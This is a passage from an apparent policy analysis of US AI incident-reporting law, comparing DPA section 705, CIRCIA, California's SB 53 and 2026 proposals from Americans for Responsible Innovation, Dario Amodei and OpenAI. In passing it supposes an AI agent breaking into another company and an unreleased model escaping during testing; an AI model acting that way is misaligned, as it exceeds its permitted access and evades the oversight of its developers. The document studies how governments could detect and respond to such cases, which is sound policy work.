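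Congress could also make section 705 of the Defense Production Act permanent by adding it to the provisions that do not expire. This would not speed up clearance, but it would prevent lapses like the six-week one in 2025. H.R. 7688 would provide most of that benefit until 2031.

The argument against permanence is that an expiry date makes Congress reconsider, every few years, a power that lets the President question almost any company in peacetime. Permanence would also not settle the dispute over whether AI safety questions serve national defence. A more modest amendment could make only the confidentiality rule permanent, so companies would know that a lapse could not weaken the protection of answers they had already given.

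### A dedicated reporting statute

Only a new statute would settle whether the government may ask frontier developers about safety as such. CIRCIA will not settle this, because it puts the reporting duty on the organisation that experiences an incident. A large developer might therefore have to report the theft of its own model weights. But if its AI agent broke into another company, CIRCIA could require the victim, but not the developer, to report the break-in.

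A new statute would produce reports much sooner if Congress wrote the definitions into it instead of leaving them to an agency. Suppose the President signed an AI reporting law on 15 January 2027. If the law left the definitions to an agency and gave it as long as CIRCIA gave CISA, the final rule would be due in July 2030. California wrote the definitions into SB 53, which took effect 94 days after the governor signed it. On that schedule, the federal duties would begin on 19 April 2027. The difference is more than three years, far more than a PRA exemption could save.

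Definitions written into a statute can also be wrong, and they are hard to change. SB 53's definition of an incident, for example, may be too narrow. President Biden's 2023 order set default thresholds that applied until the Commerce Department chose better ones. A statute could likewise start the duty on a fixed date with a rough definition and let the agency improve it by rule, though developers would face some confusion in the first year.

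Several current proposals would require information about the use of AI to build more AI. One, a framework published in October 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures would cover the part of a developer's work that outsiders find hardest to see, but the framework alone would not give officials power to act on what they learned.

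Dario Amodei's November 2026 outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would give them that power. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government authority to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could not enforce that wait unless it knew when a company had started using the model internally, so the plan depends on something like the disclosures Americans for Responsible Innovation wants.

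OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 has weaker controls. Khan (2026) reviewed it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would also report critical safety incidents, but only those involving deployed models, so an escape by an unreleased model during testing might not count.

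The blueprint doesn't define "critical safety incident." Khan compares this with CIRCIA, whose definitions were still unsettled four years after Congress passed it. The blueprint doesn't define "severe risk" either, although its testing duties and whistleblower protections depend on the term. It would also have CAISI and developers work out together how to measure AI's contribution to its own development. Khan warns that the companies could then shape the standard for whether their models count as dangerous.

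Too few staff at CAISI could undo the plan even if the definitions were good, because developers could go ahead whenever an evaluation was late, which would be most likely when CAISI was busiest. By Khan's reading, a House discussion draft implies funding of about $100 million a year. Khan thinks hiring experts, who can earn far more at AI companies, and building secure facilities for classified work would be bigger problems than computing power. One alternative to automatic permission is a limited extension when CAISI runs late.

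None of these proposals appears to address the PRA. OpenAI's recommendations on reporting and on CAISI do not mention it, and neither DiMolfetta's summary of the October framework nor the main points of Amodei's outline include an exemption. The PRA would therefore apply by default to their standard risk assessments, incident forms and published safety reports, but mostly not to testing by government evaluators.

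The omission would be a minor problem, because clearance would add little time to the rulemaking. The blueprint has a more serious timing problem. It would also override state laws on the same risks, and Khan points out that Congress could do this before CAISI had working tests or standards. Federal and state governments together would then receive less information than they do now, possibly for years if CAISI took as long as CISA has. Congress could prevent this by keeping the state laws in force until the first federal reports were due.
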